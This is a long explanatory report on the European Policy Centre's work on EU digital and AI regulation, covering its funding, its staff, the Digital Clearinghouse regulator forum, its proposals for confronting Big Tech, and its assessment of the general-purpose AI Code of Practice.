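# The European Policy Centre's work on AI and digital regulation

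## What the European Policy Centre is, who pays for it and who does its digital work

The European Policy Centre (EPC) is a think tank in Brussels that works on most areas of European Union policy, from migration and enlargement to defence, health and technology. Its analysts write short papers on laws that the EU is preparing or, in their view, ought to prepare, and it holds events where officials, diplomats, companies and campaigners debate them. Its main audience is the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, followed by the European Parliament and the Council of national governments, which amend and adopt them. The EPC has no vote on these laws, so its influence depends on officials reading its papers and attending its events.

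Digital policy is a small part of the EPC's output, and four laws come up repeatedly in that work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations may collect and use personal data, and gives people rights over the data about them. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers how online services handle illegal content and risks to society. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts competition duties on very large platforms, or "gatekeepers". The AI Act, in force since August 2024 and taking effect in stages, sorts uses of AI by risk, bans a few of them, and sets separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. *Going beyond the AI Act*, an EPC policy brief (Grossi, Torchio and Técourt, 2024), describes the DSA and DMA as part of an effort to repeat the GDPR's effect abroad. According to the brief, governments outside the EU set up frameworks similar to the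 EU's, and companies adopted EU standards everywhere to save on compliance costs.

### From consultancy to think tank

Accounts of the EPC's founding give different years, which fit together: a predecessor was founded in 1991, the EPC was legally founded in 1996, and its real work began in 1997. According to Powerbase's *European Policy Centre*, an entry in a directory of lobbying by the campaign group Spinwatch, Stanley Crossick, a lawyer and lobbyist who ran a consultancy called Belmont, founded a "Belmont European Policy Centre" in 1991 and the EPC itself in January 1997. His co-founders both times were Max Kohnstamm, a Dutch diplomat who had worked with Jean Monnet on the first European institutions, and John Palmer, a former European editor of The Guardian. According to the timeline on the European Policy Centre's *About us* page, the same three people legally established the think tank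 in the winter of 1996, with a "real start" in 1997 and one of its first papers that May. Hywel Ceri Jones, an early chairman, recalls on the same page that Crossick wanted to turn the Belmont business into a think tank, which supports Powerbase's account of a predecessor. In 2003 the EPC took its present form, an international non-profit under Belgian law.

The European Policy Centre (EPC) grew out of a lobbyist's consultancy, which sits awkwardly with its claim to be independent of "all vested interests", and critics have not forgotten it. Fabian Zuleeg, an economist, has been chief executive since October 2013, according to the EPC, and answers to a Governing Board. Each year the board adopts a work programme, which the managers propose after discussions in the Strategic Council, an advisory group that meets the analysts once a year. The EPC's *Annual Report 2024* lists 45 members of that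 council, three of whom worked for companies (Intel, Johnson & Johnson and the consultancy Bain). The chief executive of the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU sat on the board itself. Business therefore has some say when the EPC sets its priorities, but former commissioners, diplomats, academics and foundation staff fill most of the seats, and it would be an exaggeration to call this corporate control.

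### The accounts

The EPC had an income of €5,822,087 in 2025 and a surplus of just €14,845, according to the European Policy Centre's *Financing* page.

| Source of income, 2025 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions to programmes, events and publications | €3,332,422 | 57% |
| Grants | about €1.21 million | 21% |
| Membership fees | €986,031 | 17% |
| EU operating grant | €290,000 | 5% |

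Nearly all the grants come from three donors: Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation (€436,135); the King Baudouin Foundation, a Belgian charity and the EPC's long-standing strategic partner (€400,000); and Equinor, a Norwegian energy company (€290,000). The operating grant comes from an EU programme on citizenship, equality and rights that also funds other think tanks and civil society groups.

The European Policy Centre's *Contributions to projects above 3000 € in 2024* names the contributors behind the table's largest line for the previous year. The European Commission gave €2,189,984, mostly for research and foreign-policy projects. Including its operating grant, the Commission provided about 43% of the EPC's income in 2024, which made it by far the largest funder. The EU-funded projects in the annual report cover subjects like well-being indicators and exchanges with Chinese think tanks,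 so the money has no visible tie to digital laws. It could still make the EPC a little more polite towards the Commission, whose proposals its analysts spend much of their time assessing.

Technology companies give far less than the Commission. The Vodafone Institute for Society and Communications gave €211,500 in 2024, the largest project contribution after the Commission's, and Apple and Intel gave €50,000 each. Together these contributions made up about 5% of the year's income, but roughly a quarter of the project money from sources other than the Commission. Several of these contributors also pay membership fees. In July 2025, Amazon, Apple, Google and the Vodafone Institute were among nine "platinum" members, while Facebook, Huawei and TikTok were corporate members. The EPC's accounts give membership fees only as a total.

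Google is the most relevant backer here because it has supported EPC research on AI. On its project page, the European Policy Centre describes *Reconciling the digital with the social* as a collaboration with Google. The project aimed to examine how AI could help bring about a "fair digital transition", study the possible harm to labour markets, education and governance, and recommend policies. *Going beyond the AI Act* came out of that project, and in a closing note Grossi and colleagues acknowledge Google's support and say the views are their own. The size of the support is unclear. Google is not listed among the 2024 contributors, so it may have paid in another year or given its support through its membership.

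Brussels think tanks commonly take money from Google. Friends of Europe, for example, lists Google in the €101,000 to €250,000 band in its *List of Partners in 2025* (2026). According to Campaign for Accountability's *Google's Academic Influence in Europe*, Google began funding the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), one of the EPC's main rivals, in 2014.

The EPC says that "none of the financing it receives affects its independence in any way", and in June 2021 its board adopted the STEP Accord, a code for ethical policy advice. Outsiders have no direct way to check these assurances. Critics focus on the funding itself. *What if US interest drives Brussels' most influential think tanks* (2025), by the campaign group The Good Lobby, draws on an investigation by the news organisation Follow the Money, which found that at least €115 million of some €350 million in think-tank funding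 came from American sources. Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than €7 million between them in 2023, when they had an obvious interest in how the EU would apply the DMA and DSA. The paper also cites the EPC's own chief executive, Zuleeg, in support. US authorities had sent some European think tanks letters warning them off events on gender and diversity, and he took this as a sign of how financial dependence can turn into political influence.

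The aggregate figures fit the EPC rather badly. The think tanks that received the most American money, including the Brookings Institution and the Atlantic Council, got around half of their budgets or more from it. The clearly American contributors on the EPC's 2024 list (Johnson & Johnson, Apple, Intel and the US mission to the EU) gave about €212,000 in total, or under 4% of income before membership fees.

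The EPC has also published work that its paying members must have disliked. The brief from the Google project recommended extending the DMA to foreign cloud providers, which include Google, and in November 2023 the EPC published a commentary titled "AI won't be safe until we rein in Big Tech". These examples suggest that companies weren't buying conclusions, but it is harder to rule out that funding influences which subjects the EPC covers. The EPC has to raise more than half its income project by project, which gives analysts a reason to pick subjects that a sponsor will pay for, and a subject without a sponsor may never get a paper. There is no direct evidence that this has happened in the EPC's digital work, but a check for sponsor influence would need to examine the choice of subjects, because a paper can reach unbiased conclusions on a subject that was chosen to attract funding.

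### Who does the digital work

The European Policy Centre (EPC) has no digital programme, and there is little sign that it ever had one. People in two of its seven programmes have done its digital work. In late November 2026, its *The EPC team* page listed heads for programmes on Europe in the world, political economy, politics and institutions, migration, sustainability, civil society across borders, and health and "societal resilience". The 2024 annual report lists the same seven, with the last under its old name, Social Europe and Well-being.

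The European Policy Centre's closest equivalent to a digital department was the post of Lead Digital Policy Analyst for the EU Digital Agenda. Andrea G. Rodríguez held it, according to her profile at the Centre. She was speaking on digital policy by June 2022 and had probably left by 2024, because that year's annual report lists someone else as the lead. She is now an associate research fellow at CEPS.

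Most of the rest has come from the political economy programme. Andreas Aktoudianakis, an earlier analyst there, covered the digital agenda and digital sovereignty, according to the European Policy Centre (EPC). Georg Riekeles heads the programme and is the only analyst on the EPC's older "Digital" page, which gives digital policy as one of several specialities, along with trade, defence and international negotiations. Riekeles wrote or co-wrote three of the five publications listed there from 2023 to 2025. Max von Thun, who is not on the EPC's staff list, also contributed to three. Giulia Torchio led the programme's digital work in 2024, including work on implementing the AI Act. Varg Folkman was still one of the programme's policy analysts when the EPC's *Brussels Economic Security Review* (2026) came out in May.

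The second programme that does digital work is the health and social programme under Elizabeth Kuiper. Samuel Goodger joined it through the Talos fellowship, a scheme for people entering AI policy, and was AI Policy Fellow in July 2025. By 2026 Goodger was a policy analyst, covering what the European Policy Centre describes as AI, public health, education and social policy, and the overlaps between them. The Talos Network is also listed among the 2024 contributors, with €3,114. The two programmes overlap. The 2024 brief on Europe's competitiveness in AI came out under the social programme, although its subject suggests political economy, and the annual report lists Torchio in both programmes.

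By late 2026 the European Policy Centre's staff page also listed a Senior Fellow for Technology Policy, a post that was not on its list of analysts in June. Among its outside senior advisers, one covers the digital agenda, one digital transformation and cybersecurity, and one healthcare and digital health. Even so, perhaps five people regularly write on AI and platforms, in an organisation that counted 52 staff in its 2024 report.

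This arrangement seems to affect what the European Policy Centre writes. It lists AI value chains, semiconductors, quantum and clean technology among the political economy programme's priorities, under the heading of economic security. Kuiper's programme covers AI in relation to hospitals, skills and jobs. Neither programme's main subject is the AI Act as a law to be enforced. The work is also vulnerable to staff departures. Tommaso Grossi, first author of the 2024 brief, and Rodríguez had both left by July 2025.

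CEPS, by contrast, has a unit for global governance, regulation, innovation and the digital economy, known as GRID. The unit's page on the CEPS website listed 31 people, including Rodríguez. That number somewhat overstates CEPS's digital staff, since it includes associates, advisers and an events organiser, and the unit also works on health research and food labelling. But an official with a technical question about the AI Act would still find more people to ask there than at the EPC.

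### How the work reaches policymakers

Membership is the oldest channel. The EPC's list for July 2025 has 368 entries, including 63 companies, 74 professional and business associations, 57 non-governmental organisations and 44 diplomatic missions. Members take part in workshops, task forces and roundtables, and the EPC writes that they "lend legitimacy to our recommendations". The membership is broad enough to make that a fair claim, since it includes Amnesty International and Transparency International as well as Google and ExxonMobil, but the claim is weaker for any single meeting, where the mix depends on who attends.

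The EPC holds more events than it publishes papers (201 against 132 in 2024), and many are closed to the public. In one project that year, the Vodafone Institute supported research on connected devices in healthcare. EPC analysts discussed the research at a roundtable with an official from the Commission's digital department and the head of a European doctors' association, and later presented the finished work at a public debate with the same two guests. The two events brought the sponsor's subject to a Commission official's attention, regardless of what the analysts concluded.

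The EPC's larger events draw more senior officials. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, took part in an EPC conference on economic security in January 2024. The *BESF 2026 programme* (2026), for the forum that grew out of the economic security project, lists Lithuania's foreign minister and a deputy director-general from the Commission's trade department. The EPC's digital policy events have been smaller, such as a 2024 workshop on digital governance for Commission officials and newly elected members of the European Parliament. The EPC also reaches policymakers through evidence to parliaments, though the clearest digital example is from outside the EU. In June 2022 Rodríguez took part in a session of a House of Lords committee on digital fraud.

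Goodger argued for binding rules on AI literacy in *AI literacy is not a luxury*, which appeared in the news outlet Euractiv before the EPC republished it. The EPC advertises "3.31 k mentions" in the media on its home page, without giving a period or a counting method. The press list on Goodger's profile gives some reason for caution about such totals. It includes a July 2026 Politico quotation attributed to Goodger, but the quoted speaker is a colleague, Philipp Lausberg. Other entries are a post on Medium and an item in a newsletter about the AI Act. A count like this is decent evidence that journalists know to contact the EPC, but it can't show that an official read an article or that a law changed because of it.

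The EPC accepts that it tries to influence EU policy. In January 2009 it became the first major Brussels think tank on EU affairs to join the Commission's voluntary register of lobbyists, which was for anyone whose activities aim to influence EU policy. On joining, the EPC said that the only interest it represents is European integration.

Most of the evidence for the European Policy Centre's success comes from the EPC itself. In its *Annual Report 2023*, it takes credit for helping to shape the Commission's economic security strategy and reports praise from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. In the next year's report, it describes a paper on mid-sized companies, written with the European Investment Bank, as the basis for recommendations in Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness and for new Commission proposals. The Draghi claim is better evidence because readers can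 compare the paper with his recommendations. Praise from politicians is much weaker evidence, since many of them were speaking at EPC events or congratulating it on an anniversary.

The most detailed outside account of the EPC's influence concerns tobacco. Drawing on research into the industry's lobbying, Powerbase describes a campaign that British American Tobacco organised from 1995 to make the EU assess how new rules would affect business before adopting them, with the EPC as a respectable front. Hans Martens, the EPC's chief executive when the research came out in 2010, replied that the company was only a member, and not a very active one. The researchers could trace the campaign because they had the industry's internal documents. Nobody appears to have done similar research on the EPC's AI and platform work.

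## Cooperation between platform regulators and the EPC's later work on platforms

From 2019 the EPC helped run the Digital Clearinghouse, a forum in which authorities from different fields of law exchanged information about the same technology companies. Such a forum is useful because one company's use of personal data can break several laws at once. Data protection law requires a valid legal ground for using the data, competition law forbids dominant companies from abusing their position, and consumer law forbids unfair or misleading terms. Separate authorities, most of them national, usually enforce these laws.

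The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who checks how EU institutions handle personal data and advises on new laws, proposed the forum in 2016. Competition, data protection and consumer protection serve common goals in theory, the EDPS (2016) wrote, but "in reality they generally work in silos". In a speech published the following January, Giovanni Buttarelli, then the Supervisor, explained that people with only one real choice of provider are in a weak position to bargain for better privacy (EDPS, 2017). If that provider also dominates its market, he said, authorities in all three fields may have a reason to act.

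### The Facebook case

Facebook's terms of service are the best-known example. To use the network, people had to let the company combine their Facebook activity with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites that carried Facebook tools such as the "like" button. In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, prohibited this unless users freely consented. It reasoned that Facebook dominated the German market for social networks, so users had no alternative, and that consent isn't valid under the GDPR if people have no real option to refuse. It then treated the breach of data protection standards as an abuse of market power.

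Other authorities were also examining Facebook. In April 2019 the Commission and national consumer authorities got the company to rewrite its terms to make clear to users that it earned its money by using their data to sell targeted advertising. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Facebook's lead regulator under the GDPR, was investigating the company's legal basis for using the data and did not reach a decision until the end of 2022.

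Facebook's owner, Meta, argued that a competition authority had no power to interpret the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in Meta v Bundeskartellamt in July 2023, ruling that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR where it needs to do so to establish an abuse. The judgment also made cooperation a legal duty in such cases, because the competition authority must consult the responsible data protection authorities and can't contradict a decision they have already made on the same conduct.

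### Seven meetings and few decisions

The Clearinghouse met seven times, and the EDPS published a short statement after each meeting.

| Meeting | Attendance | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2017 | not stated | Platforms' terms and conditions, connected devices, "fake news", big tech mergers |
| 27 November 2017 | 20 authorities | Insecure devices, digital mergers, micro-targeting |
| 21 June 2018 | 26 authorities | Personal data in merger control, voter manipulation, personalised pricing |
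| 10 December 2018 | over 30 authorities | The real cost of "free" services, online manipulation in elections |
| 5 June 2019 | over 25 authorities | Services that charge no money, the Facebook case |
| 19 November 2019 | not stated | Data sharing, including car and banking data |
| 10 June 2020 | over 35 participants, online | Market power and special rules for the largest companies |

The statements record a lot of discussion and very little agreement. After the first meeting, the EDPS wrote that authorities should have a secure channel for communicating. The second meeting produced five areas for possible collaboration, starting with how data protection and consumer authorities could support competition authorities on digital mergers (EDPS, 2017). The third ended with talk of "future steps" (EDPS, 2018). In December 2018 the authorities agreed to keep discussing how to measure the real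 cost of a service with no price (EDPS, 2018). The following June they agreed to define rules of procedure and to explore whether to involve other stakeholders (EDPS, 2019).

The last two statements (EDPS, 2019; EDPS, 2020) contain no decisions beyond plans to meet again. Neither mentions a finished method, a set of rules or a working channel, and the meeting planned for autumn 2020 never happened.

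It would be unfair to expect much more from a voluntary network whose members kept all their own powers. The forum was meant for discussions like those of June 2019, when participants covered the German Facebook decision and the consumer action in one afternoon, within months of both. The EDPS's later concept note, *Towards a Digital Clearinghouse 2.0* (2025), credits the first forum with personal connections and better understanding between regulators. Those benefits are plausible, but the EDPS was judging its own project, and outsiders can't easily check its claims. The final meeting discussed rules that bind only the most powerful companies, which resemble those in the DMA, proposed by the Commission six months later. This is weak evidence of influence, because the Commission was already consulting on such a law.

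### What the EPC contributed

According to the EDPS's *Digital Clearinghouse 2.0* page, the EPC hosted the forum from 2019 with research centres at Namur and Tilburg universities. The academics seem to have done most of the intellectual work. Namur and Tilburg wrote the background notes for both meetings in 2019, Tilburg wrote the one for 2020, and none of the three statements mentions the EPC. The EPC's own project page, *Digital Clearinghouse*, describes the aim as a platform for regulators, policymakers and researchers, and lists a single policy analyst. The University of Namur's *DCH* page describes a project lasting until 2022, with closed roundtables for the authorities and two public conferences. As a Brussels think tank, the EPC would have been most useful for the conferences.

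The EPC's clearest contribution came after the roundtables had stopped. Its *A Transatlantic Debate*, an online event held in December 2021 under the Clearinghouse name, covered merger policy in the EU and the US. The speakers included Guillaume Loriot, a deputy director-general in the Commission's competition department; Susan Athey, a Stanford economist; and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who had succeeded Buttarelli as Supervisor. One question for them was whether authorities should consider privacy when they assess a merger. Events like this may be why the concept note describes the first forum as meeting until 2021.

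When two companies with large sets of personal data want to merge, data protection authorities can't block the deal, and competition authorities have traditionally looked at whether it would raise prices or lower quality. For a free service, weaker privacy can count as lower quality if the companies had been competing on privacy. Sceptics reply that the GDPR will still bind the merged company, and that competition officials have no good way to put a value on privacy.

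The Commission has since moved towards including privacy in merger reviews. Its draft merger guidelines list privacy among the factors to assess, along with choice, innovation and security of supply, according to the trade news outlet PYMNTS. The legal test is still whether the deal would significantly impede effective competition. The EPC deserves some credit for putting the question to a senior competition official in public, but probably not much more, because the EDPS had been pressing for a joined-up approach since 2014.

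### The proposed successor

The overlaps have increased since the first forum stopped meeting. In *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, Zenner and Koomen (2026) count 171 EU digital laws and 315 bodies that enforce them. TikTok's recommender system, the software that chooses which videos to show, has to comply with the DSA, the GDPR, the AI Act and the EU's audiovisual rules, which different regulators enforce.

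In January 2025 the EDPS proposed a "Digital Clearinghouse 2.0", and a year later it held a conference about it in Brussels. *Key elements of the EDPS concept note ‘Towards a Digital Clearinghouse 2.0’* (Wiewiórowski, 2026) described a forum of existing national and EU cooperation bodies, which would join only the discussions that concerned them. No member could impose the agenda, and the forum would report publicly on its work. It would also have a permanent secretariat and a secure system for exchanging information, which the first forum apparently never got.

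Wiewiórowski accepted that a forum wouldn't be enough. Two authorities investigating the same conduct by the same company often lack a legal basis for sharing what they know, and only new legislation can provide one. Some countries have found partial solutions. According to Wiewiórowski in *Breaking Silos*, Dutch regulators have started to warn each other when they open an investigation, and they hold joint meetings with companies.

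Some authorities hardly enforce the law at all, which is a harder problem. Zenner and Koomen point out that in 2024 Germany's data protection authorities issued 416 fines and Spain's issued 281, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten. Fines are a crude measure of enforcement. Better communication can't do much for an authority that lacks staff or the will to act. This is a good argument for the independent enforcer that Zenner and Koomen want, though member states would have to give up far more power to create one.

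As of 2026 the new Clearinghouse was still a proposal, and the EDPS wrote that the legislation it needs is "not yet on the cards". Regulators have instead been addressing overlaps between laws one pair at a time. In September, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). Under these guidelines, a platform should stop collecting data to profile users once they choose a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. The EDPB and the Commission have also drafted joint guidelines on the DMA and the GDPR and agreed to write others on competition and data protection, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB summarises conference on cross-regulatory cooperation in the EU*.

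The EPC appears to have no part in this cooperation, but its former partners do. Inge Graef of Tilburg presented *Lessons learned from the Digital Clearinghouse 1.0* (Graef, 2024) at an EDPS seminar, and Alexandre de Streel of Namur gave a keynote at the EDPS's 2026 *Digital Clearinghouse 2.0* conference. The programme on the conference page lists a panel moderator from CEPS but nobody from the EPC.

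### The argument for confronting Big Tech

In April 2023 the EPC was still looking for common ground with Washington. A discussion paper (European Policy Centre, 2023) drew on workshops held with the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, partly on data and technology rules. The EPC's work on platforms became much more combative because of Donald Trump's return to the White House in January 2025.

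In the op-ed *How the EU should stand up to Trump's Tech Bros oligarchy* (2025), Folkman and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute responded to a report that the Commission was reconsidering its DMA investigations of Apple, Google and Meta. The Commission denied the report. Their central claim is that Trump would take a concession as weakness and come back with bigger demands. They also argue that dependence on a few American companies had become a security risk, with Elon Musk promoting the German far right on X, and that European companies need room to grow.

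The main trouble with this is that the US might retaliate. It is the EU's largest export market and underwrites much of its defence. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Big tech, Donald Trump, and “techno-imperialism”*, European leaders also feared retaliation from the platforms. Folkman and von Thun acknowledge the tariff threat but don't estimate the damage, so their case rests heavily on a guess about how Trump negotiates. The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025) later gave that guess some support, finding that the new administration had shown little willingness to defend the companies in disputes with national authorities. It advised the EU to stand its ground while cooperating where interests overlapped.

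A month after the op-ed, von Thun, Riekeles and Kuzev set out a fuller programme in *Doubling down, not backing down*. Pencho Kuzev's organisation, the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, is a German foundation close to the Christian Democrats. They argue that the EU has treated competition, privacy and harmful content as separate problems when all of them result from the size and power of the same companies, a view that Riekeles and von Thun had already applied to AI safety in 2023. They want the Commission to consider three tools:

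- **Suspending services.** The DSA already allows a temporary suspension by court order, but only if other powers have failed and the breach involves a crime that threatens life or safety. The EU could amend the law to allow permanent bans for election interference, espionage or foreign propaganda.
- **Breaking up companies.** EU competition law permits this, but the Commission has rarely tried it. Changes to the DMA and to antitrust procedure would make it easier.
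- **Trade retaliation.** If the US used trade threats to stop the EU from enforcing its laws, the EU could respond through its anti-coercion instrument, a 2023 law. Possible targets include Tesla cars, Starlink equipment and cloud providers' public contracts.

Von Thun and colleagues return to the old Clearinghouse problem in one of six supporting actions. They complain that data protection regulators have little involvement in merger and antitrust cases, and point to a proposal for a taskforce of "Chief Enforcement Officers" from the main Commission departments. They also want more money for enforcement, perhaps from levies on the companies, and pressure on Ireland and Luxembourg to apply the GDPR properly.

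The proposal for permanent bans is the weakest part. Von Thun and colleagues answer the charge of censorship by pointing to the DSA's strict conditions, but their amendment would relax those conditions, and "foreign propaganda" is a much vaguer ground for a ban than a threat to life. As evidence that bans work, they cite X giving in to Brazil after a suspension in 2024. Brazil's supreme court had also frozen money belonging to Starlink, another Musk company, so the suspension may not be the only reason X gave in.

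There is also a tension in how the two pieces justify enforcement. The op-ed says that "the law is the law", and the longer paper praises the Commission for opening cases on objective criteria. Yet the paper also asks the EU to treat the companies as "essentially political actors" and to consider trade measures against firms close to the US administration. Such retaliation may be legitimate in a trade dispute, but a company appealing against a DMA fine could quote the paper to argue that the fine was political.

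The paper also weakens its own claim that the US government opposes any regulation of its tech giants by noting that the same government was still trying to break up Google and Meta. Meyers (2025), in *Improving transatlantic cooperation on digital competition*, draws the opposite conclusion from a similar observation, arguing that because the two sides have similar priorities, dialogue between their regulators could produce consistent approaches to mergers and antitrust.

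The EPC seems to have published little on disinformation. Its digital work page lists no paper devoted to the DSA, disinformation or AI in elections, although the list is incomplete and other programmes may have covered them. Of the papers listed, *Doubling down* covers these topics most fully, calling for immediate action against bots and fake accounts and a much tougher line on recommender systems. Its claim that an open public square doesn't need such systems is too hasty, because a feed that simply shows the newest posts favours whoever posts most, including spammers.

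The Commission continued its enforcement in 2025. In April it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA. Meta was fined for making users either pay or let it combine their data, a practice that developed from the one in the German case. In September the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology. In December it fined X €120 million under the DSA, on the three points that were still undecided when *Doubling down* came out.

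Fears that the Commission would abandon the rulebook therefore proved too pessimistic, at least for 2025. But the Commission relied on fines, which von Thun and colleagues had dismissed as a cost of doing business, and it let Google propose its own remedy before deciding whether to break up the company. The EU also accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports that July without using the anti-coercion instrument. Trump threatened a trade investigation over the Google fine, and in December the US imposed a visa ban on former commissioner Thierry Breton. These reprisals were milder than many European leaders had feared, though banning X or breaking up Google might have provoked worse ones.

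## Rules for general-purpose AI, from the 2023 negotiations to the 2026 amendments

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it wanted to regulate uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, rather than the underlying models. The European Policy Centre (EPC) seems to have taken up the subject late, as the earliest AI paper on its digital page is from April 2023. The page omits some of the EPC's work, however, so an earlier response may exist. By April 2023, ChatGPT had reached 100 million users, and lawmakers had to fit general-purpose models into a law that the Commission had not designed for them.

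In the European Policy Centre's *AI has escaped the sandbox*, Riekeles called the response to general-purpose AI the "decisive test" for the EU. The draft law envisaged "sandboxes", controlled environments for testing new AI, and Riekeles saw the rapid spread of ChatGPT outside them as a sign that regulation had already failed. This is a little unfair, since the law wasn't yet in force and nobody had designed the sandboxes to hold every new model. Riekeles wanted competition policy to stop a few companies from becoming the only entry points to AI. The commentary also suggested strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if nobody can prove carelessness. Its warning that the rules were more than three years away was about right, because the Commission could not start enforcing them against general-purpose models until August 2026.

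### Market power as a safety problem

In November 2023 the European Policy Centre published "AI won't be safe until we rein in Big Tech", by Riekeles and Max von Thun. Britain had just hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and large AI companies made a voluntary agreement on safety testing. OpenAI had just been through a leadership crisis. Riekeles and von Thun argued that both events showed why the EU couldn't rely on goodwill.

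They argue that a handful of tech giants control the computing power, data and technical expertise needed to build a large model. They say this forces smaller developers to sell up or accept one-sided deals, and cite Google's purchase of DeepMind and Microsoft's $13 billion partnership with OpenAI as examples. The giants can also steer people to their own models through the search engines, browsers and cloud services they already dominate. More users bring more data and lower costs per user, so an early lead keeps growing until the market "tips" to a few companies. Other businesses build products on those companies' models, so a bias or error in a model spreads to every product that uses it.

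Riekeles and von Thun propose three remedies. Competition authorities should investigate deals between Big Tech and AI start-ups and break them up where necessary. Model providers could also have fiduciary duties, which would legally require them to put someone else's interests first, as trustees must. The EU could also treat the largest providers as public utilities, possibly through the DMA, and require them to serve customers fairly and operate safely.

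The cascade argument is a good reason to regulate base models, but it doesn't depend on market power. A small company's model would spread its flaws just as widely if enough developers used it. Riekeles and von Thun partly concede this when they accept that even a competitive market would have few providers, so regulation would still have a large role.

Breaking up market power could make models safer in some ways. Customers could leave a careless provider, and products built on different models wouldn't all fail together. But companies racing each other have less time for testing, and *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warned that the international race to invest in AI was likely to heighten the risks. Competition also does little to prevent the worst kinds of misuse, since it takes only one model to help someone build a weapon. Competition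 enforcement looks like a decent remedy for exploitation and lock-in but a poor substitute for safety rules.

The other two remedies are underdeveloped. A trustee usually acts for a known group of people, while a model provider's decisions affect business customers, users and strangers whose interests conflict. Utility status fits cloud computing better than models, because a utility normally has to serve everyone and a safe provider sometimes has to refuse service. EU guidance for model providers now lists restricting access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure. Lawmakers adopted neither idea in the AI Act, which bases extra duties mainly on what a model can do rather than on how dominant its provider is.

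### The Paris summit

Riekeles and von Thun had also criticised the Bletchley summit for "fixating on far-flung existential risks" at the expense of everyday harms. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025), a later EPC commentary by Torchio and Francesco Tasin, was much more favourable. It credited Bletchley with concrete results, including a declaration by 28 countries and the first national AI safety institutes, and criticised the Paris summit of February 2025 for dropping AI safety. The US and UK refused to sign the Paris summit's final statement, which contained no substantial safety commitments.

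They advised Europe to treat the new emphasis on growth as an opportunity, stay active in the summits and remain firm on enforcement. They also opposed withdrawing the AI Liability Directive, a proposed law on compensation for harm from AI. They hoped Europe could attract talent and funding by taking AI's social and environmental harms more seriously, which is optimistic, and they offer no evidence for it. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats, which is close to what Riekeles and von Thun had wanted in 2023.

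### How the Code of Practice works

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published three weeks earlier, explains how companies can meet them. Independent experts drafted it with input from nearly 1,000 participants. Companies don't have to sign and can prove compliance in other ways. However, in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and said it would focus on whether they were following the Code.

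Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes such risk if training a model took more than 10^25 computing operations. The chapter's chairs assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be in this group.

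Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework for managing risk that states how much risk it considers acceptable. For each model, it identifies the systemic risks, tests for them and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. If the risks aren't acceptable, it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It sets out its reasoning and test results in a Model Report for the AI Office. It also has to report serious incidents, within two days if a model contributes to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and within 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

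The Code changed a lot over four drafts. The most contentious changes were to how it ranked risks and how it treated datasets that other organisations had collected.

| Version | Systemic risks | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Lists six systemic risks | Crawlers must respect websites' opt-outs and avoid pirated sources |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Adds a lower tier of "additional risks for consideration" | Companies make reasonable efforts to check that third-party datasets comply with copyright law |
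| Third draft, March 2025 | Makes the lower tier sound even more optional | Companies only try to find out whether the crawlers behind such datasets respected opt-outs |
| Final version, July 2025 | Drops the lower tier but singles out four risks | No commitment on third-party datasets |

The copyright column draws on Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First draft of the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and two articles by the law firm Slaughter and May, *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* and *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code*. The safety rules also became more compact, going from 16 commitments for models with systemic risk in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to ten in the final chapter, though a lower count doesn't by itself mean weaker rules.

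### The EPC's brief on the Code

The EPC's most detailed work on the AI Act came in September 2025. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, judged the final Code an "acceptable compromise" that needed amending at its next review. They welcomed outside evaluation of the riskiest models and the end of the ranking of systemic risks. Their main complaints were that regulators would get full reports only when a model came out, that the drafters had removed protection for whistleblowers, and that the copyright rules covered only web crawling. They recommended that the EU:

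- make companies share interim Model Reports with the AI Office before release
- restore the whistleblower protections
- add more risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, to the Code's list
- extend the copyright rules to other sources of data, such as live streams and connected devices
- set official procedures for drafting codes, with more transparency and fairer representation
- hire more people for the AI Office, especially technical experts

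The brief's strongest complaint is about late reports, and the Code's text is slightly worse than the brief suggests. A company must normally submit its Model Report by the time it releases the model. But if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it provides an interim one without delay. A company could also use a powerful model internally for months before any report is due.

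Torchio and Goodger go too far, however, when they write that the final Code lacks safeguards during development. It requires companies to test models throughout development, protect unreleased models from theft and stop work if the risks become unacceptable. The AI Office also sees each company's framework, which includes estimates of when its models will reach the next level of risk. But the Code doesn't require companies to routinely send the AI Office their test results before release, and interim reports could fill that gap. These reports would describe unfinished models whose abilities may still change, so the AI Office would need enough experts to interpret them.

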